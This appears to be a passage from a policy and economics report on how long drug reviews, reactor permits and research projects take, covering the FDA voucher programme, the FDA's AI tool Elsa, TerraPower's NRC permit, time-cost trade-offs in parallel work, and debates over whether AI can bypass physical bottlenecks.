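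The bitopertin refusal is evidence that a voucher does not guarantee approval. Reviewers had doubts, took twice the target time and turned the drug down.

Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA also appears to have stopped publishing its refusal letters. Other companies could use these letters to avoid the same mistakes, and without them the public may find it harder to judge future cases.

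### AI tools in drug review

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that runs on a large language model. The agency said reviewers could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare labels and write code for databases. When the agency announced an earlier pilot, it quoted a scientist who had finished tasks in minutes that used to take three days. In December 2025 the agency added "agentic" tools, which can carry out several steps of a task in sequence.

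For the voucher scheme, the FDA was exploring AI tools for its filing checklists, with human reviewers checking the output. This is a sensible place to start, because a missing table or data file is easy to confirm. Speeding up the filing check could save at most 60 days. The FDA had already cut the check to about three weeks for Foundayo, and it hasn't attributed that to AI.

The FDA has not published a comparison of review times with and without AI, so the three-day example is anecdotal and applies only to certain tasks. Staff told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. If a reviewer has to check every statement in a summary against the original, the summary saves little time. The tools are probably more useful for searching, or for rerunning an analysis that a statistician can verify, than for judging whether a benefit justifies a risk.

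AI could shorten reviews by more if companies used it before they applied. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, a second review cycle added a median of 435 days, almost one and a half times what Foundayo's voucher saved. An AI tool that found an inconsistency or an incomplete factory record before submission could save more calendar time than one that read the finished application instantly, though it couldn't repair a trial that tested the wrong dose.

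### TerraPower's permit in Wyoming

TerraPower wants to build a 345-megawatt reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor, called Natrium, uses liquid sodium as a coolant instead of water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had little recent experience with such designs, so TerraPower began discussing its plans with the agency years before it applied.

The company chose a two-stage process. It first needs a construction permit, for which the NRC examines the site and the preliminary design. Later it needs an operating licence, for which the NRC examines the final design and the plans for running the plant.

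| Step | First plan | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a construction permit | – | 28 March 2024 |
| NRC accepts the application for review | – | 21 May 2024 |
| Final environmental statement | – | October 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | August 2026 | 1 December 2025 |
| Commissioners authorise the permit | – | 4 March 2026 |

The acceptance check took 54 days, about as long as the FDA allows for filing. Two reviews then ran in parallel. In the safety review, NRC engineers considered what would happen if pumps failed, sodium leaked or an earthquake struck, and whether the design left enough margin. They settled many questions in audits, examining the company's files and speaking to its engineers instead of exchanging formal letters. A separate committee of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examined the design.

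In the environmental review, officials studied the effects on water, wildlife, land and the people nearby. They asked the public which effects to study, then published a draft for comment. NRC rules set a minimum of 45 days for comments on such drafts. The comment period probably did not lengthen the overall review, because the safety review ran at the same time and took longer.

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing for every construction permit, even if no one objects. The five-member Commission that heads the NRC uses the hearing to check whether its staff reviewed the application adequately, and has recently held such hearings in writing. In all, the NRC took 706 days: 54 to accept the application, 559 for the staff's reviews, and 93 from the final safety evaluation to the decision, including the hearing and the vote.

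Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff finished reviewing TerraPower's construction permit application about eight months earlier than they had first planned, but the plant may not open eight months earlier as a result. TerraPower had already started work in June 2024 on the non-nuclear parts of the site, which didn't need the permit. In 2022 it had postponed the opening from 2028 to at least 2030 because the only commercial supplier of its special fuel was in Russia. That delay of two years or more was about as long as the entire permit review.

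### The 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on any application to continue operating an existing one. The order also requires the NRC to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so that it loses income if a review takes too long. The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until November 2026, to complete them.

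TerraPower's review had been under way for a year when Trump signed the order. In July the NRC moved the target for the final safety evaluation to the end of December 2025, and it finished a month early. The order probably contributed to this, but NRC staff had planned their work with an experienced applicant, and Congress had already directed the agency to become more efficient in a 2024 law. The staff finished the evaluation a little over 18 months after accepting the application. The final decision came more than 21 months after acceptance, so a project with the same timetable would miss the new limit.

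For later applications, the NRC has planned shorter reviews from the start. It allowed 18 months for X-energy's reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas and 17 months for a small reactor that TVA wants to build at Clinch River in Tennessee. The NRC took about 42 months to review NuScale's first small reactor design, finishing in 2020. That review covered a complete design, while the newer ones cover preliminary designs, so the shorter schedules do not mean the NRC has become twice as fast at the same task.

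The two-stage process also makes it easier to grant early permits on time. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of sodium reactors, objected that the NRC had left serious questions about TerraPower's design for the operating licence. One is whether the reactor needs the thick containment building that surrounds most American reactors. The law allows the NRC to postpone such questions, and the company builds at its own risk while they are open. But refusing a licence becomes awkward once a plant costing billions has been built, and a late design change could add more time than the faster permit saved.

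As with the vouchers, the push for speed has raised doubts about the regulator's independence. Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, three weeks after signing the order. The other commissioners may have concluded that their own jobs were at risk, although there is no evidence that this affected the vote on TerraPower.

### What faster reading would shorten

Neither agency publishes how many days of a review its staff spend reading. The work can still be sorted by what sets its length.

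| Part of the review | FDA | NRC | Effect of faster reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and analysis | Trial data, chemistry, label | Accident analyses, site, environment | Large |
| Applicant's answers | New analyses, sometimes new data | Calculations, design changes | Questions arrive sooner |
| Inspections and tests | Factories and trial hospitals | Site measurements, later the plant itself | Small |
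| Periods fixed by law or rule | Notice of public meetings | Public comment, hearing | None |

The 60-day filing check and the ten-month and 18-month periods belong in the first row because they are maximums rather than fixed periods, and an agency can decide sooner. A comment period is a minimum, so officials must wait for it to end even if they have finished everything else.

An applicant may need anywhere from an afternoon to a year to answer a question from the FDA. A company with good software can quickly produce a different statistical analysis of an existing trial, but if the FDA asks for a longer trial, the company has to wait for patients again. Faster reading by reviewers helps in both cases because the FDA can ask its questions sooner. If a reviewer finds a fault in week two instead of month six, the company has more than five extra months to correct it before the deadline.

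The FDA asks for 120 days' notice before a voucher application that involves foreign inspections, twice the usual notice, which suggests that these inspections can become the slowest part of a fast review. Inspectors have to arrange travel to the factory and may need to see it while it is making the drug. A company can shorten the wait by using a factory that has recently passed an inspection.

A company makes some of the measurements for a reactor review before it applies. NRC guidance calls for at least 12 months of weather data from the site, which engineers use to estimate where the wind would carry a leak. The company can't shorten this period, but it can start collecting the data while it is still designing the plant. The tests behind the reactor's materials take longer. Those for Alloy 617 took 12 years.

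As a rough illustration, suppose that staff spent half of the 559 days of review in Wyoming reading and analyzing, and the other half waiting for answers, comments and advice. If the reading and analysis were instant, the total would fall from 706 days to about 426, or 14 months. Halving the number of questions as well would save up to 140 more days, but the number of questions depends mainly on the quality of the application.

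### The cost of delay and the harm that review prevents

Rasonque shows why patients want faster decisions. In a trial of 500 people with previously treated pancreatic cancer, median survival was 13.2 months with the drug and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. The FDA said it approved the drug 6.5 months before its deadline. About half of the patients starting chemotherapy on the day of approval could have been expected to die before that deadline.

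The harm from a delay is the number of patients who miss the drug multiplied by what each would have gained. If 500 people a month would have started Rasonque, an invented figure, a wait of 6.5 months affects 3,250 of them. If each loses 6.5 months of life, the difference between the medians, the total is about 1,760 years. The loss would be smaller in practice because some people could already get the drug through a special programme that began in May. For a drug that is no better than existing ones, the same delay does patients no harm.

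In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to estimate the total benefit of faster reviews over a whole period. The 1992 law that introduced the fees had let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide much sooner. They valued the additional months on the market at $18 billion to $31 billion for companies and patients, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 per year. Their extreme upper limit for the harm was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew as unsafe.

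By this estimate, faster review did far more good than harm. But it measures benefits by the economic value of drug sales, not by the number of patients who lived longer. The figure for harm includes only drugs that left the market, so it omits injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The gain also came from employing more reviewers, so it is weak evidence about what happens when fewer reviewers have less time.

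Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries in the late 1950s, is the classic case of regulatory review preventing harm. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its safety data were inadequate and held up the application for more than a year. By then doctors elsewhere had discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where some doctors had handed out trial samples. The decisive evidence came from patients in other countries during the delay, and Kelsey could not have found it by reading the application more closely.

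Evidence about deadlines is more relevant to the vouchers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the most serious kind of warning. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

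FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant difference. Carpenter and other co-authors used revised data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around informal deadlines. Regulators approve more drugs than usual in December, at month-end and before holidays, and those drugs later have more reports of serious side effects.

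Drugs with difficult data may take until the deadline to review, which would produce some of this pattern even if reviewers didn't rush. That explains the holiday pattern less well, since a drug's risks are unrelated to the calendar. Most likely, reviewers under pressure sometimes approve a drug when, with more time, they would have asked another question. A different study, cited by CSPI, found 38% more safety-related label changes among drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes between 1997 and 2014. This is weaker evidence about review speed, because some of those routes also accept smaller trials or surrogate endpoints, which may be why the drugs needed more changes.

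A two-month review target could be fairly safe if reviewers can miss it without penalty, as they did with bitopertin, and if someone else does their other work. It is riskier when a company or politician has already announced the date. Only a dozen voucher drugs have been approved, most of them less than a year ago, so it is too early to judge from side effects how their safety compares with that of other drugs.

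Researchers have no such statistics for reactors because accidents are too rare. The cost of delay is easier to estimate. A company that has spent $1 billion before it gets its permit, and pays 8% interest a year, loses about $6.7 million for each month it waits. The main evidence of a review's benefit is the faults it finds. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found one in NuScale's design. Boron in the water helps keep the nuclear reaction stopped, but after certain accidents, water with too little boron could collect and restart the reaction if it flowed back into the core. NuScale changed the design.

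Trump's 2025 executive order directs the NRC to reduce this committee to the minimum the law requires and to confine it to questions that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The boron problem would surely have qualified, but someone would first have had to examine the design closely enough to notice it.

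## Which waits planning and parallel work can shorten

The FDA reviewed Foundayo in 71 days once officials gave it priority, but priority would not shorten the two years of follow-up in a bone density trial. The table lists the longest wait from each of the eight cases, its main causes, which of the three ways around it are available, and the best reduction achieved or planned.

| Case | Longest wait | Main causes | Run faster? | Start earlier? | Replace? | Best reduction |
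|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chip | Tape-out to first use | Process, queues | Yes | Partly | No | 13 months (planned) to about 10 |
| TSMC in Arizona | Installing machines, transferring the process | Skills, testing | Yes | Partly | Partly | 24 months to 9 (planned) |
| Power for data centres | Delivery of a large gas turbine | Queue | Slowly | Yes | Yes | Over 60 months to 18–36 |
| Dies and forgings | Making a reactor vessel | Process, checks, queue | Yes | Yes | Not yet | 36 months to 28 |
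| Ageing tests | 100,000 hours of creep | Evidence | Partly | Yes | Partly | 137 months to about 46 |
| Osteoporosis trials | Follow-up of patients | Evidence | Partly | Partly | Yes | 60 months to 24 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Phase III trial | Evidence | Yes | Yes | Partly | 26–48 months to about 4 |
| Regulatory review | Standard drug review | Reading, procedure | Yes | Yes | No | 12 months to 71 days |

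The waits for the chip and the reactor vessel, where physical processing takes up much of the time, fell by less than a quarter. The other six waits fell by at least 40%.

People often saved this time by accepting something slightly different from what they had been waiting for. Turbine buyers took smaller and less efficient machines, engineers extrapolated from shorter creep tests, and the FDA accepted bone density in place of fractures. Few of the savings came from making a physical or biological process run faster.

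These are also the best results, not typical ones, and two of the rows are based on plans. The vaccines and voucher drugs had priority over other work, so the average reduction would be smaller if every company tried to copy them.

### Starting before the result is known

Suppose step A takes 12 months and step B, which depends on A's result, takes eight. In sequence they take 20 months. If the company guesses A's result and starts B at month 6, the project can end at month 14. But there is a probability q that A's result, when it arrives at month 12, proves the guess wrong. B then has to start again, and the project ends at month 20 after all. The expected length in months is:

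14 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 14 + 6q

With the same probability q, six months of work on B is wasted. If q is 10%, the project takes 14.6 months on average and wastes 0.6 months of work. If q is 80%, it takes 18.8 months and wastes 4.8 months of work to save 1.2 months.

Each month saved therefore means q/(1−q) months of wasted work. A company that values launching a month earlier at ten times the cost of a month's work on B should take the risk whenever q is below about 91%. Investors take a similar risk when they pay for a data centre before the previous one has earned anything. Epoch AI assumes they mostly won't do this in its estimate of longer lead times.

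In this calculation q is the same no matter when B starts, so a company that gains from starting at month 6 gains even more from starting at month 4. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997), Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney argue against the common advice to overlap as much as possible, warning that careless overlapping can raise costs and lower quality. They apply their model to the development of pagers and car doors.

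*Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* explains the two things their model depends on. "Upstream information evolution" is how A's result changes before it becomes final. "Downstream sensitivity" is how much rework B needs when A's result changes. For example, if a designer alters a part after the toolmaker has finished the mould, the toolmaker has to revise or remake the mould.

The next table adds the first of these to the example. The values of q are invented, and they fall as A progresses and the company's guess improves.

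| B starts at month | Chance of a restart (q) | Expected length, months | Wasted work, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 40% | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 20% | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 18.2 | 0.2 |

Month 6 gives the shortest project, but month 8 is probably the better choice because it adds less than two weeks and wastes a third as much work.

Lower sensitivity also helps. If a wrong guess means two months of rework for B instead of a restart, starting B at month 6 gives an expected length of 14 + 2q months, or 14.8 when q is 40%. Toolmakers lower a die's sensitivity by leaving extra metal where the design is most likely to change.

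Overlapping two steps saves no time if the same people do both. If step A needs 12 months of the whole team's work and step B needs 8, the team needs 20 months however it divides its time. Any wasted work on B then makes the project longer than if the team had done the steps in order.

It also fails when nobody can specify B without A's result. A company that has to choose one of five doses for a large trial, with no idea which is best, has an 80% chance of choosing wrongly. Sometimes B can't start even on a guess, because it needs the physical product of A. A chip factory, for example, can't lay wiring over transistors it hasn't made yet.

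The calculation is also a poor guide when a wrong guess does irreversible harm, because it counts only wasted work. A vaccine maker can throw away doses it made too early, but it may not be able to reverse the harm from injecting people with a vaccine that turns out to be unsafe.

### Trying several designs at once

A team can also shorten a search by working on several designs in parallel. Suppose it takes four months to build and test a design, and each design has a 30% chance of working. Trying one at a time, the team needs 1/0.3 = 3.3 rounds on average, or 13.3 months. If it tries n designs in each round, and they succeed or fail independently, the average time in months is:

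4 / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

With four designs per round, the chance that at least one works is 76%, and the average search time falls to 5.3 months. The team builds an average of 5.3 designs instead of 3.3, so it spends about 60% more on designs to save about 60% of the time. With eight designs per round, the search takes an average of 4.2 months and 8.5 designs, which saves only about one more month. Adding more designs cannot shorten the search below four months, because one round takes that long.

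Designs from the same team are rarely independent, however. Suppose all four rest on a shared assumption that has a 50% chance of being right, and each design has a 60% chance of working if it is. A single design still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the four works is only 49%, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong. Four drugs aimed at the same target in the body, for example, share the assumption that the target matters in the disease.

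Parallel work also gives up some learning. Suppose the designs are independent, but a team that builds them one at a time learns enough from each failure to raise the chance of success for later designs, first to 50% and then to 70%. A team that builds four at once misses these gains because it has to choose all four before it has learned anything.

| Assumption | One at a time | Four at once | Months saved |
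|---|---|---|---|
| Independent designs, no learning | 13.3 months, 3.3 designs | 5.3 months, 5.3 designs | 8.1 |
| Shared assumption, no learning | 13.3 months, 3.3 designs | 8.2 months, 8.2 designs | 5.1 |
| Independent designs, learning | 8.8 months, 2.2 designs | 5.0 months, 5.0 designs | 3.8 |

In the second row, the team picks a new shared assumption after each failed round. If it kept the same wrong assumption, parallel work would not help.

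A team pursuing several designs at once can reduce the risk that they fail for the same reason by choosing designs that differ as much as possible. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes how the United States began with five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. Officials' ranking of the five changed several times. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 it had proved intractable and officials had cancelled its production plant. If they had backed only the centrifuge, they would have lost most of a year.

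Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, work out the best mix of parallel and sequential testing when one of several candidates is right. Expensive tests favour testing in sequence, and slow tests favour testing in parallel. The table illustrates this with 12 equally likely designs, of which one works. In the first cost column, a test costs $10,000 and each round of delay costs $100,000. In the second, these costs are swapped.

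| Plan | Average tests | Average rounds | Cost, slow cheap tests | Cost, quick expensive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 at once | 12 | 1 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Three batches of four | 8 | 2 | $280,000 | $820,000 |
| One at a time | 6.5 | 6.5 | $715,000 | $715,000 |

If a test and a round of delay each cost $100,000, the three batches are cheapest, at $1 million compared with $1.3 million for either extreme.

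Cheaper tests therefore push companies toward running more of them in parallel, while faster tests push them toward running tests one after another. Loch and colleagues cite drug discovery, where automated chemistry and screening made tests so cheap that companies went from testing 5 or 10 compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. In the car industry, computer simulation cut the time for some tests to almost nothing, so engineers can learn from each result before they choose the next test. If a round took one month instead of four in the learning example above, building one design at a time would take 2.2 months. This is faster than building four at once in four-month rounds, and it takes fewer than half as many designs.

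A 1999 version of the paper concludes that unreliable tests make parallel work more attractive, but the abstract published in 2001 concludes the opposite.

How much testing time can be saved also depends on the product's structure. Loch and colleagues repeat an example about a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If a thief hears a click whenever one dial is right, opening the safe takes about 500 tries on average. If only the full combination gives any response, it takes about 50 billion billion. Engineers who can test parts separately likewise need fewer tests, and they can run those tests at the same time. A car-body panel is closer to the second case, since correcting one feature can disturb the others, and so is a chip-making process in which distant steps interact.

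### The price of speed

Overlap and parallel work both save time but require extra work. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) models a project with many possible approaches, each unlikely to succeed. He shows that the expected cost rises at an increasing rate as the expected time falls.

In one of his examples, a team has ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 89%. His formulas give the following averages for three schedules.

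| Schedule | Approaches run | Periods taken |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two batches of five | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| All ten at once | 10 | 1 |

Moving from the first schedule to the second requires about two extra approaches and saves three periods, but moving from the second to the third requires more than three further approaches and saves only a third of a period. So moderate parallel work is often worthwhile, while the greatest possible speed makes sense only when delay is very expensive, as it was in the pandemic.

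Managers don't need to plan the batches very precisely. If 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, are spread over six periods, the cheapest schedule runs six in the first period and 17 in the last, because an early success would make the later ones unnecessary. But Scherer finds that this schedule costs only 3.3% less than running ten in every period.

Spending more can save both time and money. Scherer reviews an example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to complete. Otherwise, completing the design takes 50 months and $100 million.

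| Strategy | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58 months | $90 million |
| Two in parallel | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| Three in parallel | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| Up to three in sequence | 65.7 months | $80.4 million |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the second makes the air force less likely to have to complete a bad design. In the last row, which Scherer added, the air force is willing to abandon a bad prototype and start another. It would pay the least but wait the longest, so there is again a trade-off between time and money.

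In the early 1960s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest way was also the cheapest. He had a point about very slow projects, where the costs of offices and managers run for longer. The economist Thomas Marschak also found theoretical exceptions to the trade-off between speed and cost, and Abernathy and Rosenbloom later built more specific models of parallel strategies.

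The theory is better developed than the evidence from real projects. Scherer says the trade-off is exceptionally difficult to measure because companies can seldom repeat a research project under controlled conditions. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) cite late-1960s studies by Scherer and the economist Edwin Mansfield as evidence that research spending produces more knowledge when a company spreads it over a longer time.

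Dierickx and Cool call this effect a time-compression diseconomy. Their example is a business student who can't learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice as much of everything except time. Suppose a company's know-how grows each year with the square root of its spending, and that spending $1 million a year for two years produces two units of know-how. Producing them in one year would cost $4 million, twice the original total, and producing them in six months would cost $8 million.

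Such know-how may partly explain why TSMC expects to equip its second Arizona factory so much faster than its first, and why new rivals find it hard to catch up. But Dierickx and Cool don't claim that everything a company builds up behaves this way, and they note that a rival can sometimes do without it. Xerox had an extensive network of technicians to service its copiers. Canon designed copiers that needed less service, so it didn't need to spend years building an equal network.

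### Can AI find ways round the waits?

People who expect powerful AI to transform industry and medicine disagree about how much physical waits will hold it back. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task once other things are scarce. He lists five limits:

- the speed of the outside world
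- the need for data
- the unpredictability of some systems
- laws and human habits
- the laws of physics

He expects these limits to constrain progress heavily at first, but thinks AI will find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. He forecasts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times.

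Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose 100 discoveries take a year each. If they form 20 separate chains of five, enough laboratories working in parallel could make them all in five years, whereas a single chain would take a century. Amodei believes most major discoveries are independent, and that many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

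CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that faster thinking could have brought forward, because the wait was for an idea. But the connections behind such discoveries look easier to make in hindsight, and some discoveries may have needed tools that didn't exist when the first clue appeared. Amodei also assumes that a drug can go from start to finish in about a year. The COVID-19 vaccines did so under very favourable conditions, but Teslo's objections make that pace doubtful for chronic diseases.

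Others think Amodei is too cautious or too hopeful. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* sees no argument that AI will stop improving at the level of the best humans. Amodei argues in a footnote that even smarter AI would add less than people imagine because other limits would dominate. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight than he does to human failings and to institutional and legal constraints.

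*The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that physical production could grow rapidly. In the first stage of this growth, AI directs human workers through phones or sensors and reorganises whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could raise output about tenfold. It reasons that the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average, that the best firms are about three times as productive, and that many office workers would move to manual jobs.

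In the second stage, robots build factories that make more robots. Forethought calculates that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own equipment each year, so equipment could reproduce itself in about two years, or in one year or less with AI in charge. Forethought's appendix gives a slightly more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

The tenfold estimate is very rough. The best firms often have better machines, products or locations, and advice to workers can't provide those. It is also an estimate of output, not of lead times. Ten times as many forges could shorten the queue for reactor vessels, but hydrogen would not leave each vessel any faster.

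Forethought acknowledges that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that building faster costs more. The effect of such a delay on growth is smaller than it may seem. If existing equipment makes new equipment worth a times its own value each year, and the new equipment starts work after L years, the yearly growth rate g follows from:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

If a is 1 and new equipment starts work at once, the stock doubles in about eight months. A two-year delay raises the doubling time to about 20 months, and a four-year delay raises it to about 28. Long lead times slow growth without stopping it, because companies can build many factories at once. This holds only if the supply of every essential part grows at the same pace, and the supply of turbine blades and EUV machines has grown much more slowly.

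The Gradient's 2023 article *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes the opposite view. Much of its evidence about what AI can't do is out of date, but its argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that evidence. It imagines an economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and construction no faster, the economy may only double. When half of the work is writing, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.

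The Gradient applies this to research too. If AI reads every paper instantly but people still have to move liquids between test tubes, research can go only as fast as that manual work. The essay adds that laws and politics already keep many existing technologies out of use, and that AI may lengthen some procedures. It quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who points out that an opponent of a building project can now produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which someone then has to answer.

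The table sets out the premises each side needs and how far the eight cases support them.

| Premise | Needed by | Support from the eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| A few rounds of trial and error are enough | Amodei | Weak so far: only 5% of surveyed chip projects succeeded at the first attempt |
| New methods can replace slow steps | Amodei | Good, but bone density took 12 years to win acceptance |
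| Institutions move faster when the benefit is large | Amodei | Good for COVID-19 vaccines and some cancer drugs |
| Better direction speeds up physical work | Forethought | Fair: TSMC plans to cut installation from 24 months to 9 |
| Suppliers expand as fast as demand | Forethought | Poor: turbine orders far exceed output |
| Some essential steps stay slow | The Gradient | Good: even the best times range from two months to almost four years |
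| Slow steps have no good substitute | The Gradient | Poor for turbines and fracture trials, better for chip manufacturing |

Amodei's premise about new methods is well supported, but new methods and materials gain acceptance slowly, as Alloy 617 and powder metallurgy did. If AI found a replacement for a slow test, companies would probably still use the old test for several years while they gathered evidence for the new one.

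The bottleneck view is therefore more convincing for the next few years than for the next few decades. Its supporters are right that speeding up one step often just moves the wait to another. But their argument depends on the slow steps staying essential, and people without powerful AI have already found substitutes for several of them. Forethought's forecast is the hardest to judge from these cases, because none of them involved robots that could do most of the work. The turbine shortage suggests that the first obstacle to the growth it predicts may be manufacturers' fear of overbuilding.
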